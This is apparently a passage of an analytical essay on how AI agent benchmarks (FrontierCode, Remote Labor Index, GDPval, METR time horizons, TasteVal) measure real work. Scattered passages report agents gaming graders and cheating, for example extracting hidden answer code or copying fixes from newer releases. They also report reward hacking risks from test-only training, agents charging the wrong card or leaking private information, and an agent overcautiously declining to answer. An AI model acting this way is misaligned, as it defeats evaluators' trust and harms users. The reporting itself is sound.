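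These rates are weaker evidence of the agents' ability than they seem, because developers can give agents the jobs that suit them and discard bad output before anyone else sees it. Acceptance also does not always involve a review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests receive none.

Some projects also accept changes more readily than others. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied changes to the files that set up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of pull requests with undisclosed agent involvement, compared with 78.9% of human ones. But within the same project, after allowing for factors such as the size of the change, the merge rate was 4.0 percentage points lower for undisclosed agent pull requests than for human ones, and 10.4 points lower when the agent's involvement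 was disclosed.

Even so, this is a much smaller disadvantage than in METR's study, where maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests and 68% of the human ones. Human selection and feedback probably explain much of the difference, which supports METR's caution about ability. Selection and feedback also take people's time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Zhong and colleagues in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human code.

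Researchers disagree about how often bugs cause real projects to reject agents' work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes two studies. Ehsani and colleagues attributed most rejections to reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicated work, and failing builds or tests. Hindi and colleagues found that functional failures were the most common reason, but only among rejected pull requests with review comments, and most rejected pull requests had no comments on specific lines of code. A maintainer who closes a pull request without comment may have found a bug or may not have reviewed the code at all.

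Maintainers also accept changes that don't work as intended. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 changes that agents had written to make software faster and that projects had merged. Eighteen made the software faster, while nine brought no significant gain or made matters worse. Twenty-eight of the changes came with tests, but in 17 of those cases the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was not evidence of a speedup. The maintainers would have learned more from a simple speed measurement than from reading the code. Holistic grading therefore works best alongside good tests.

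### How training on tests could widen the gap

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader only runs tests, a clear patch and a tangled one earn the same reward if both pass. A patch that works only for the tested cases earns more than an otherwise sound one that fails a test because of a small mistake. Training therefore makes the model pass more often, but it makes the code easier to maintain only where that helps the model pass.

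Training can also reward outright cheating. CAISI, a US government center that evaluates AI models, found agents gaming the graders in its own tests. If training makes this behavior more common, *k* will fall from one model to the next.

METR raised this possibility in August 2025. Its later results do not show it happening, but they are too noisy to rule it out. Code quality improved from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is some evidence against it, since a reward based only on tests would not directly encourage better style.

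Developers can also have an AI model judge the quality of the code and include its verdict in the reward. METR thought the gap between tests and human review would be less likely to last if such judges worked well. However, a model could learn to write code that the judge rates highly but a maintainer would not accept. People would still have to review some of the code to check for this.

### Benchmarks that score mergeability

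Some newer benchmarks try to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's work. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, cited METR's experiments as one reason for building such a benchmark. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks from projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task.

For each task, the maintainer lists the criteria a patch should meet and marks some as blockers, meaning that failing them would prevent a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

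The benchmark checks the criteria in several ways. Ordinary tests check what the code does. The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail. This check would have caught the useless tests in *Merged, Not Measured*. To catch unnecessary edits, the benchmark limits which files the agent may change and by how much. An AI model judges readability and style against the maintainer's written criteria. No person reviews each patch, so the benchmark is an automated approximation of holistic grading.

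A task from the C++ project jsonschema shows how strict the blockers can be. The agent had to create one function for printing warnings and use it throughout the code. For long warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output was correct, but if a developer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero. A reviewer could reasonably send the patch back for this flaw, though a developer could fix it in a few minutes.

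When FrontierCode launched, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, compared with 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, according to The Decoder. Much of that difference comes from the choice of tasks, because the model scored 51.8% on the full set of 150. Claude Fable 5, released the same month, scored 29.3% on FrontierCode and 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. It more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on FrontierCode, the stricter benchmark, so in this case progress went beyond passing tests.

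These results also bear on METR's suggestion about better prompting. FrontierCode's prompts include the project's rules for testing, linting and style, yet the models of June 2026 still failed most of the hardest tasks, so missing instructions cannot explain the whole gap. Fable 5's higher score suggests newer models are better at working out what a maintainer wants without more help from the user.

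Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, is harder than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and it has 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as finding the same bug in a second place that the prompt does not mention. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, while the next model, Grok 4.7, scored 28.6%. On version 1.1, those three were within seven points of each other. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

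Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because it trains its own coding models and also runs Claude models inside Devin, as Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) describes. It keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also makes it hard for outsiders to audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench. The rankings show no clear sign of favoritism. Of the eight models Cognition compared on version 1.1, its own model, SWE-2, came third, and it came sixth on version 2.0.

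The same two models lead another vendor's benchmark. Senior SWE-bench, part of Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, reports a "tasteful solve rate" on senior-level programming tasks. Opus 5.5 scored 39.3% and GPT-6 Astra 36.8%. Snorkel removed five tasks from the scoring after catching agents cheating, for example by copying fixes from newer releases of the software. Stricter standards for code quality do not prevent that kind of cheating. To address it, FrontierCode has since version 1.1 given a zero to any run flagged for unfair use of the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

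Human developers might also score well below 100% on FrontierCode, so Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% does not mean that it is half as good as a human contributor. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition says its checks often found edge cases that the original changes had missed. METR's maintainers also rejected about a third of the merged human patches.

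It does mean that at least 49.1% of the model's attempts cleared every blocker, because an attempt that fails any blocker scores zero and no attempt can score more than 100%. By late 2026, the best model's patches met the maintainers' essential requirements about half the time, without reviewer feedback, on tasks Cognition had chosen for their difficulty.

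## Benchmarks made from paid professional work

Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks from tasks in professionals' jobs, such as producing a floor plan, a legal memo or an advertising video. Tests can check much of what a program does, but not whether a client would accept work like this. In the two best-known benchmarks, people compare the AI system's work with a professional's. This answers some of the skeptics' complaints about artificial tasks and shallow grading, though the results depend heavily on the jobs and grading method each group chose.

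### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. Its 240 projects mostly came from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The projects cost $143,991 in total and took professionals more than 6,000 hours. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, but some very large projects raise the averages to about $630 and 29 hours.

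Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the work that the professional delivered. The agent receives the brief and the files, and submits finished work without asking the client anything. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's on a three-point scale:

1. The AI's work does not satisfy the brief as well, or is so much worse in quality that a reasonable client would not accept it.
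2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's work.

The majority view determines each project's score, and the automation rate is the percentage of projects that score 2 or 3. Manus, the best agent at launch, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, a rate of 2.5%.

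Mazeika and colleagues chose holistic grading because detailed checklists had not worked well. A design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but nearly everything failed, and two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers also audited every AI deliverable that evaluators had marked as a success, which is more reassuring than the agreement rate. However, evaluators know which version is the professional's, which could bias them against the AI.

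The benchmark covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting weeks for a result. It also leaves out work that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser, such as the server side of a website. The remaining projects are mostly visual or audio, such as 3D models, architectural drawings, animation and music.

Most of the early failures came from clear defects in the work rather than strict grading. In roughly 400 evaluations, 45.6% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8% were inconsistent. Some had several of these problems. Agents delivered eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, and drew houses that changed appearance from one view to the next. They did best at tasks like making sound effects for a retro video game,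 separating vocals from a song, designing logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts. Manus's six successes were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so it succeeded mainly on cheaper projects.

### From 2.5% to about 16%

The automation rate rose slowly, then quickly. The table lists rates from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard and the number of projects each rate implies.

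| Agent or model | Results known by | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

Some reports, including Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, give Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that only 218 of the model's projects could go to evaluators before the US government restricted access to it. The 16.1% matches 35 successes out of 218, and the leaderboard's 15.8% matches 38 out of 240, so evaluators probably graded the other 22 projects later and accepted three of them.

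Both the models and the conditions they worked under improved. At launch, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed, according to Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a larger budget, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A second agent also reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it.

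Better elicitation accounts for some of the rise, but probably not most of it. Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and more software than the first agents, but completed only nine projects. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with the July improvements, yet Fable 5 succeeded on nearly twice as many projects. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, mainly because Fable 5 costs more to run. A difference of 18 projects is also too large to attribute to luck, unlike the differences of one or two projects among the earlier models.

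Fable 5 is the highest entry on the July leaderboard, which predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Both newer models score considerably higher on other benchmarks, so the best rate by late 2026 may well be higher.

People are still needed to grade this work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on four earlier systems. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate from human graders, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, more than twice the human graders' rate. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a picture of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge can notice only by opening the model in the right software. The AI judge ranked the systems in nearly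 the same order as people did, so it could still be useful for tracking progress.

### GDPval and its much higher scores

OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, covers more ordinary office work. OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote for a customer, using a spreadsheet of prices and standards from the World Health Organization. The tasks took professionals seven hours on average.

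Experts in the field compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, then pick the better one or call a tie. The usual summary figure combines the AI's wins and ties, so it is the closest equivalent of the automation rate.

On GDPval, GPT-4o, released in 2024, won or tied against humans 13.7% of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. By October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues were describing models as near human parity on the kinds of tasks in GDPval. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

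Later results are less useful for comparing models with people. The best-known outside version of GDPval, run by Artificial Analysis, uses an AI model to compare systems with one another rather than with professionals. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. Taking fewer turns makes Astra more efficient but doesn't show that its work is better.

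The 74% may be somewhat inflated. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about the choices of the experts, who may have favored work that looked polished over work that a paying customer would find more useful. About 5% of the tasks have also become easier. For example, one requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, written as if that period were still in the future, but a model with web access can now look up what happened.

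### Why the two benchmarks disagree

GPT-5.2 won or tied on 71% of GDPval tasks but succeeded on only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. It ran at its highest reasoning setting on GDPval and at a medium setting on the Remote Labor Index, but that difference is very unlikely to account for a gap of nearly 70 points.

Length alone is a weak explanation for the difference, even though Remote Labor Index projects take people about four times as long on average. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates did not fall as projects got longer. Models still could not do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

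Missing information doesn't explain the gap either, because both benchmarks supply the information needed for the task and little else. However, GDPval tasks mostly involve text and spreadsheets, while a freelancer's files may include photographs, audio recordings and scanned floor plans.

The type of output probably matters most. GDPval mainly calls for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which models can write as text or code. An agent checking an animation or a 3D model has to operate graphical software, look at the result and notice any errors. Agents in 2025 were poor at this, and often had to use unfamiliar substitutes because programs such as Photoshop do not run on Linux. They did much better on the Remote Labor Index projects that resembled GDPval tasks, such as report writing and data visualization.

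The two benchmarks also define success differently, and neither standard is always stricter. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index can fail because of a missing file, whereas an imperfect GDPval report can still win if the expert likes the professional's version less. But Remote Labor Index work can be slightly less polished than the professional's and still count, as long as it satisfies the brief equally well and a client would accept it. The same small difference could lose the comparison in GDPval.

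Models can also score poorly on office files when the grading is different. MBABench 2.0 has 101 expert-written tasks on building financial models in spreadsheets. The leading system, Astra running in Codex, passed only 15.8% of them, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page. Astra is a much newer model than GPT-5.2. High scores on GDPval therefore don't mean that models have mastered spreadsheets. Models may still be useful for work outside animation and design, even though they scored low on the Remote Labor Index.

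### Stricter grading and messier files

*Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor with 480 tasks divided equally among investment banking, law and management consulting. In one task, the agent must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The relevant documents are mixed in with files about an unrelated client and other countries' laws. An AI judge checks each answer against a list of required facts.

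These tasks take professionals only about two hours, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The clutter may be one reason, but Mercor also used AI models to help make the tasks harder, so the score doesn't measure how often a model would fail at a typical two-hour task in a bank or law firm.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, collected 1,490 tasks from more than 250 experts in 55 fields. PYMNTS (2026) covered it in July under the headline *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. The experts submitted projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. Programs compare most of the agents' work with the expert's. Often the work must first meet a basic requirement or it scores zero. For example, a cutting tool's path must not collide with anything.

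The best system, GPT-5.5 in Codex, earned full marks on 26.2% of the tasks according to PYMNTS, and on 24.0% according to the current version of the paper. Sun and colleagues ran these tests on only the 152 public tasks out of 1,490. GPT-5.5 earned full marks on 38.1% of the tasks in the easiest group and on none in the hardest.

Many of the failures were partial. GPT-5.5 averaged 64.7 out of 100 on the easiest tasks. But Sun and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.7's failures and found that about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach, a problem that more lenient grading would not remove. They attribute these failures to a lack of specialist knowledge. Agents often improvised a script when an expert would have used the standard software.

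Newer models also do better here. On Snorkel AI's archived *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 passes 38.2% of 147 public tasks and GPT-6 Astra passes 34.2%.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), released in November 2026 by the OpenClaw Foundation and its partners, covers personal errands rather than professional work. Its 100 tasks are based on patterns in more than ten million requests to AI assistants. Most tasks come with a large collection of files, typically nearly 200, including out-of-date notices and conflicting records. An agent must meet every requirement to pass. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of its attempts, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9%.

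One task shows how much these pass rates depend on the requirements. The agent has to find a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that support its choice. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. Another 518 failed solely because the agent didn't name the right files. That requirement might not matter to someone planning dinner, but lawyers and accountants often have to show where a figure came from.

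Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that 51% of failures across the benchmark involved leaving out information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. Better instructions or a final check could probably help agents report information they already have. More seriously, 11.2% of attempts that got everything else right broke a safety requirement, such as keeping private information out of an email.

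### Why high scores would not mean automated jobs

Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect scores on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents would not show that AI systems could take over whole jobs. In all three, the agent receives one complete set of instructions, works alone and hands in the result. An employee often has to find out what the client wants, ask for missing details, revise the work after feedback, and keep the company's policies and other projects in mind. The benchmarks leave most of this out. Brand and Burnham accept that a self-contained brief is more realistic for freelancers, who usually know little about a client's business.

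They still expect agents to become more useful in practice as they improve on these benchmarks. If agents could do nearly all such tasks, many jobs would change greatly but not disappear. Professionals would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, much as programmers have begun to do.

*WorkWorlds* (2026) directly tests part of this argument. Agents met 68.0% of the grading criteria when they had to work within the records of a whole simulated company, and 76.7% when experts built an environment around the particular task. The comparison used only eight tasks, so the true difference could be anywhere from one to about 16 points. Task-specific environments do seem to make tasks easier, but the agents coped fairly well without them. The comparison does not cover changing requests or difficult clients, which may be harder for agents than cluttered files.

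### The low level and the fast rise

Both skeptics and their critics can cite the Remote Labor Index. Even Fable 5 failed on about 84% of the projects, but the best automation rate rose sixfold in about nine months.

The rise is strong evidence that models were improving at more than benchmarks like SWE-bench. Fable 5's score on the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro was about three and a half times GPT-5's, but its automation rate was more than nine times as high (15.8% against 1.7%). Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, because 230 of the 240 projects are private and none of the descriptions can be found by searching the web. The better setup accounts for part of the increase, and the ratio looks dramatic partly because GPT-5 automated only four projects. But learning only to pass coding tests would not explain improvement at jewelry design or animation.

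In percentage points, though, the coding score rose by 57, to 80.3%, while the automation rate rose by only 14. The coding score was therefore a very poor guide to how much freelance work Fable 5 could do.

A 16% success rate is also too low for a client to give the model every kind of project. If Fable 5 used its full $150 budget every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950, including failed attempts, compared with an average of about $630 for a professional's work. Most attempts probably cost less than $150, but the client would also have to check each one. Trained evaluators took about 11 minutes per project, with a professional's version for comparison. A client who used the model only for the kinds of work it does well could get much better results than these averages.

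## Longer tasks, reliability and tasks that need judgment

On the Remote Labor Index, agents did about as well on long projects as on short ones. But they usually do worse on software tasks that take people longer, and METR bases its best-known measure of AI progress on that pattern.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human. METR usually reports it for a 50% success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study of METR's method by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), puts GPT-4's time horizon at about four minutes.

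METR starts by timing people on its test tasks. The version it introduced in January (METR, 2026) has 228 tasks, mostly in software, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. Software engineers typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a single slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

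An AI agent then attempts each task several times on its own, and a program scores the results. For each agent, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. If *p* is the chance of success, *t* the task's length and *h* the 50% time horizon, the curve is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β* × log₂(*h*/*t*)

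The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls each time the length doubles. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero and *p* is 50%.

An agent with a 60-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% chance of success on a task of about 12 minutes, and a 95% chance on a task of about two minutes. At an 80% chance of success, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.3, which is how many times the hour must be halved to reach 12 minutes. An agent with a one-hour horizon is therefore far from able to take over an hour of someone's work unsupervised.

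In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with an average of every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The best public models reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

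### How far to trust the numbers

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The horizons also depend on statistical assumptions, and a March note by METR (2026) suggested that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, though METR was very unsure of this.

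A tenfold increase in task length also does not always add the same difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI systems than tasks taking two minutes, whereas outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with length. Extending the length of tasks models could complete from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago, so this does not explain the recent growth in the length of tasks they can complete.

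Cheating is a newer problem. In June tests, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs with cheating.

### Clean tasks and messy work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, that METR's tasks are too artificial for the trend to mean much. Some of the best evidence for this comes from METR, whose original 2025 paper listed five ways the tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, and the agent never has to deal with other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, few penalize a single mistake, and the surroundings seldom change unless the agent changes them. METR (2026) adds,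 in a note on the measure's limits, that its tasks are self-contained and that none involves several rounds of discussion with a person, whereas most human projects lasting months require collaboration.

In its 2025 paper, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result, because those tasks were closer to real work. That is a fair criticism of how people used the paper's graph in 2025, but the models tested are now far behind the best ones.

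Witkin also argues that the human times are too long. METR paid the engineers by the hour, although with bonuses for speed, and they often had little experience with the kind of task they received. On some issues from METR's own code, its staff were 5 to 18 times as fast as outside engineers. A "five-hour" task might therefore take an employee who knows the code less than an hour, so a time horizon could greatly overstate how much of an employee's work a model can replace.

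METR answers that the trend matters more than the level. It argued in its 2025 paper that even if the measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, continued growth would in under a decade produce agents that can do days or weeks of software work. Recent growth strengthens this argument. At 3.6 months per doubling, a tenfold correction, or 3.3 doublings, would set the trend back by only about a year.

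Witkin replies that the errors may not be the same for every task. If people with the right expertise save the most time on long tasks, METR overstates the length of those tasks the most, and the true growth is slower. For example, if each doubling in METR's human times were only a 1.5-fold increase for an expert, the doubling time would be about six months instead of 3.6. That would still be very fast growth. ErnestScribbler could not test the related possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, and has asked METR for the data.

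A better test is to compare horizons with success at real work. The gap can be large, as METR's study of maintainers showed. On November 18, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how well agents did the work of the company's own researchers. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take two to four hours. If success falls as tasks get longer, these agents probably succeed half the time on tasks of around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of the best horizon in METR's update.

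Agents' success varied widely with the kind of work, which a single time horizon doesn't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

The gap looks bigger at a stricter success rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes a comparison by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam put the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave about five hours and 11 hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam found that the gap had roughly tripled since June.

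Skeptics would expect the gap to keep widening if models were improving mainly at clean tasks, but there are other possible explanations. Staff may give harder work to better models, which would hold down the success rate. Also, 80% horizons of nine or 16 minutes fall in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes with task length. If the same is true of the companies' tasks, a small drop in the success rate could cut the horizon from half an hour to a few minutes. The ratio of 41 is therefore a poor measure of how much less useful the models are at work.

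In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the newest, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Errors, recovery and consistency

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has 20 necessary steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

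Small gains in accuracy per step therefore make a large difference on long tasks. At 97.5% per step, the agent has the same 36% chance of completing a task twice as long, with 40 steps. Its score on a benchmark of single steps would rise by only 2.5 points. So time horizons can keep doubling while scores on easier benchmarks barely move.

Agents can often recover from mistakes, whereas this simple model assumes that one mistake ruins the task. A coding agent may run its program, see it crash and fix the fault. If it repairs four out of five mistakes, only 1% of steps end in a lasting error, and the chance of completing all 20 rises from 36% to 82%. Errors are also correlated, because an agent may get most of the steps wrong if it misunderstands the instructions but nearly all of them right otherwise.

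The table compares a METR-style curve with a model in which a fatal error is equally likely in every minute of the task. Both use a 60-minute horizon, and the METR-style curve has the slope from the earlier example.

| Task length | Success on the METR curve | Success with a constant risk of fatal error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% | 98% |
| 12 minutes | 80% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% |
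| 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

On the METR curve, the agent succeeds less often on short tasks, and far more often on long ones, than multiplying a fixed success rate per step would predict. The agent's ability to recover from mistakes could explain part of the difference. Another part arises because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so a few long ones are easy for an AI system and some short ones are hard. Multiplying steps is therefore a poor way to calculate the success rate at one task length from the rate at another.

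An average success rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Imagine two agents that each pass half of their attempts on a benchmark. One always solves the same half of the tasks. The other has an even chance on every task, so it would pass five attempts in a row at the same task only about 3% of the time. The first would be much easier to put to work, because its users could learn which tasks to give it.

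Success rates also don't distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Princeton researchers, tested nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 attempts in all. The researchers used AI models to help search the logs of four benchmarks for odd behavior. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, and others found the benchmark online and looked up the answers. Some were too cautious on AssistantBench, a test of web research whose instructions warned against guessing. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, sometimes found the information it needed but declined to answer.

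A grader may give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that charges the wrong card, but a business would much prefer the agent that declines. Even if an agent notices that it charged the wrong card, the payment may be hard to reverse. Kapoor and colleagues also found that having a model reason for longer made it less accurate in most of their comparisons, so using more computation was not a dependable way to prevent errors.

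Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are better at sustaining useful work. In a benchmark of AI research that allowed 40 hours of computing time, 21% of GPT-5's runs were still improving their results after 30 hours, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. But models still make serious mistakes, as when they broke safety requirements on ShellBench.

### Tasks without a quick answer

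An agent can recover from a mistake only if it finds out about it. Programmers can often test a change within seconds, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was worth choosing. Epoch AI notes that tasks with checkable answers also suit training by reinforcement learning, and warns that the recent speed-up in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

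METR's November 2026 update included some tasks of this harder kind. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, the models rated philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had already used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

The models were worse than people at rating the arguments. On evaluation design, METR's staff considered none of the models' proposals useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Yet according to the same summary, METR rated Opus 5.5's performance "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Faisal describes the result a little differently, saying that no design was good enough for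 METR to use. Most likely, the best designs showed promise but still needed too much work.

On coding and optimization tasks in the same update, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. So the same generation of models could be excellent at improving a program but mediocre at deciding what a test should measure. The models were also improving at judgment, but METR had few tasks that required it, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on those tasks to remain hard to establish.

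### A test of research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found models ahead of experts at work that also seems to need judgment. It measured part of what AI researchers call taste, namely deciding which experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result. Its eight tasks include choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts.

The model under test only describes each experiment, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The model then plans the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours on a single high-end graphics chip or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with recent experience at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts tried each task, and the best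 human attempt was the standard for comparison.

The main measure is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so its choice of experiments was 2.3 times as efficient as that of the best expert on each task. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks and Opus 5.5 refused one of them. Each run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

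Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, however much computing time they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of recent acceleration. Much of the newest progress has therefore been in reaching good results sooner, which is valuable when computing time is scarce but less impressive than a three-month doubling time sounds.

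TasteVal and METR's evaluation-design task test different parts of judgment. In TasteVal, someone has already chosen the problem and defined success. After an experiment, the model can get a score that has little noise and usually takes less than ten minutes to compute, and it can drop the idea if the score hasn't risen. Someone designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring and has no score to check that choice against. Jaffe and Sherburn say they did not test the ability to pick problems worth solving.

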